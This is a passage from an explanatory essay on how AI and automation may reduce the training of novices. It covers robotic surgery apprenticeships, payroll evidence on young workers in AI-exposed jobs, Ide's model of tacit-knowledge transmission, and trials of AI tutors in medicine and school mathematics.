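The example assumes a sudden and total loss. If the model took five years to arrive, the specialist would lose only the last five years of extra income, worth about $102,000 today. O'Connor points out that she might even gain if AI tools made her more productive or led to better-paid work. Ford's veteran engineers, for instance, reprogram faulty AI tools as part of their jobs, but a company can offer such work only to people it intends to keep.

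### Trainees with less to do

A model trained on today's specialists can preserve some of what they know, but new people still have to learn the work. Many professions train them by giving them the simpler tasks, which are often the easiest to hand to a machine.

Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing surgery at American teaching hospitals and published his findings in 2019. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so a trainee holds back tissue, puts in stitches and gradually takes over more of the operation. With a da Vinci robot, the surgeon can do most of the operation alone, so the trainees he observed spent much of their time watching. When they did get the controls, the surgeon could take over again at once, and often did after a small mistake.

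A minority of trainees became competent anyway, by methods that Beane called shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, so they got less general training. They rehearsed on simulators, studied videos, and sought out operations where they could work near the limit of their ability with little supervision. These methods broke the profession's norms, and few trainees had the chance to use them.

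The robots that Beane studied made no decisions and did not operate by themselves. Trainees lost practice because the surgeon needed less help, so a tool can disrupt how people pass on expertise without acquiring any itself. His study covered only a few hospitals while they were still adapting to the robots, and the hospitals may have improved their training since.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

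If AI is having a similar effect in offices, firms may be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for signs of this in records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Firms were mostly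 hiring fewer young people and did not appear to be dismissing more of them.

The economists suggest this is because AI replaces codified knowledge, such as that learned from courses and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge. The new version of their paper, from August 2026, includes a rough test that scores occupations for codified knowledge mainly by the education they require, and for tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training they require. Employment grew more slowly for young people in the occupations where codified knowledge mattered most, and faster for experienced workers in those where tacit knowledge mattered most. After the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the pattern for experienced workers remained statistically significant.

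This is weak evidence about what machines can learn, because a job that requires long experience may still depend on knowledge that people could state or record. Even if the economists are right about current models, the advantage of experience may shrink as developers buy more of that knowledge.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive and say they can't settle the question. Critics have proposed several other causes:

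- Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to take on beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for remote work made only a modest difference in the payroll data.
- Others blame the rise in interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and allowing for it in the new version hardly changed the estimate.
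- Education makes a large difference. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap in young people's employment growth shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after allowing for the share of graduates. That could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what universities teach.
- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and were already declining, relative to others, before ChatGPT. By the economists' estimate, about 13 points of a 30-point fall since mid-2020 only undid the boom.

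The payroll sample has a higher share of large firms than the economy as a whole. In the government's American Community Survey for 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about two points, which could be due to chance. The payroll gap has widened since then, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks it every month. There is fairly strong evidence that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind at the firms in ADP's sample, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

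### Who learns from whom

Counting jobs could miss part of the problem. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, uses a mathematical model to show that automating junior work can slow the spread of tacit knowledge even if every novice still finds a job. He makes these main assumptions:

1. People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts.
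2. Each expert's work includes N units of routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. This number is always greater than one.
3. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.
4. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, so they can pay for a good mentor only by accepting low wages. Wages can't fall below zero.

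Because each working expert trains more than one novice, there are not enough novices for every expert. The least skilled experts go without, and their methods die out. The best experts' methods spread, and in the long run output grows each period by a factor of

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when outstanding experts are less rare.

If machines take over more routine tasks, output rises at first because machines do these tasks better than novices. The best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker experts, who can now find staff. But those novices learn less and later have less to teach.

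Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, θ = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. Each expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30 per cent a period. If machines take over another 0.5 units, each expert trains only 1.2 novices. Output immediately jumps 68 per cent above what it would have been without the new machines, but growth falls to about 10 per cent a period. The lead shrinks to 41 per cent after one period and 19 per cent after two, and is gone after three. After four periods, output is 16 per cent lower than it would have been. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, the economy would seem better off for almost 30 years. The numbers are only an example, but they show why early productivity gains can't rule out this kind of harm.

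Firms in the model fail to prevent this because the best experts get too little of the benefit from training people. Novices would pay more to train with them, but they have no money and their wages can't go below zero. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores part of what the novice would have gained.

The result can reverse if automation saves experts enough supervision time, because they can then take on more projects and may train more novices overall. New kinds of work that only people can do also speed up growth in the model. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better. He cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms. But he acknowledges that this evidence doesn't show where the displaced juniors went, and his model depends on their ending up with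 worse mentors.

His assumption that people learn by working near experts has some support. In a study he cites of a large American company, young software engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues. The idea that tacit knowledge can spread only this way is more doubtful. If a machine can learn part of a leading expert's skill from records, a novice at a mediocre firm might learn it from the machine.

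### Can AI teach the novices?

The customer-support study is the best evidence that this can happen at work. New agents who had the assistant improved much faster and seemed to keep some of the benefit when it broke down.

A machine can teach hand skills too. In a trial that Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues at McGill University published in 2022, 70 medical students practised removing a brain tumour on a simulator. Some received feedback from a program that compared their instrument movements with experts', some from a human instructor watching remotely, and the rest received none. Those taught by the program improved most on an automated measure of skill. A later analysis found that they had also slowed their hands, which took them further from expert technique. Similarly, a model trained on a rubric may get worse at whatever the rubric leaves out.

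Help with a task can also get in the way of learning it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school pupils GPT-4 to use while practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils with no chatbot, but scored 17 per cent lower than them when both groups took an exam without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores. Similarly, an assistant that drafts every reply for a junior lawyer may teach her less than one that asks what she has overlooked.

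The trainees Beane studied could see everything excellent surgeons did, but they needed time at the controls. An AI tutor can make that time more productive, but a hospital still has to provide it, and an operation takes longer when a beginner does part of it. Hospitals used to get useful work in return because surgeons needed the trainees' help. Now that surgeons can operate without that help, a hospital has to accept slower operations to train people whom another hospital may hire once they are good.
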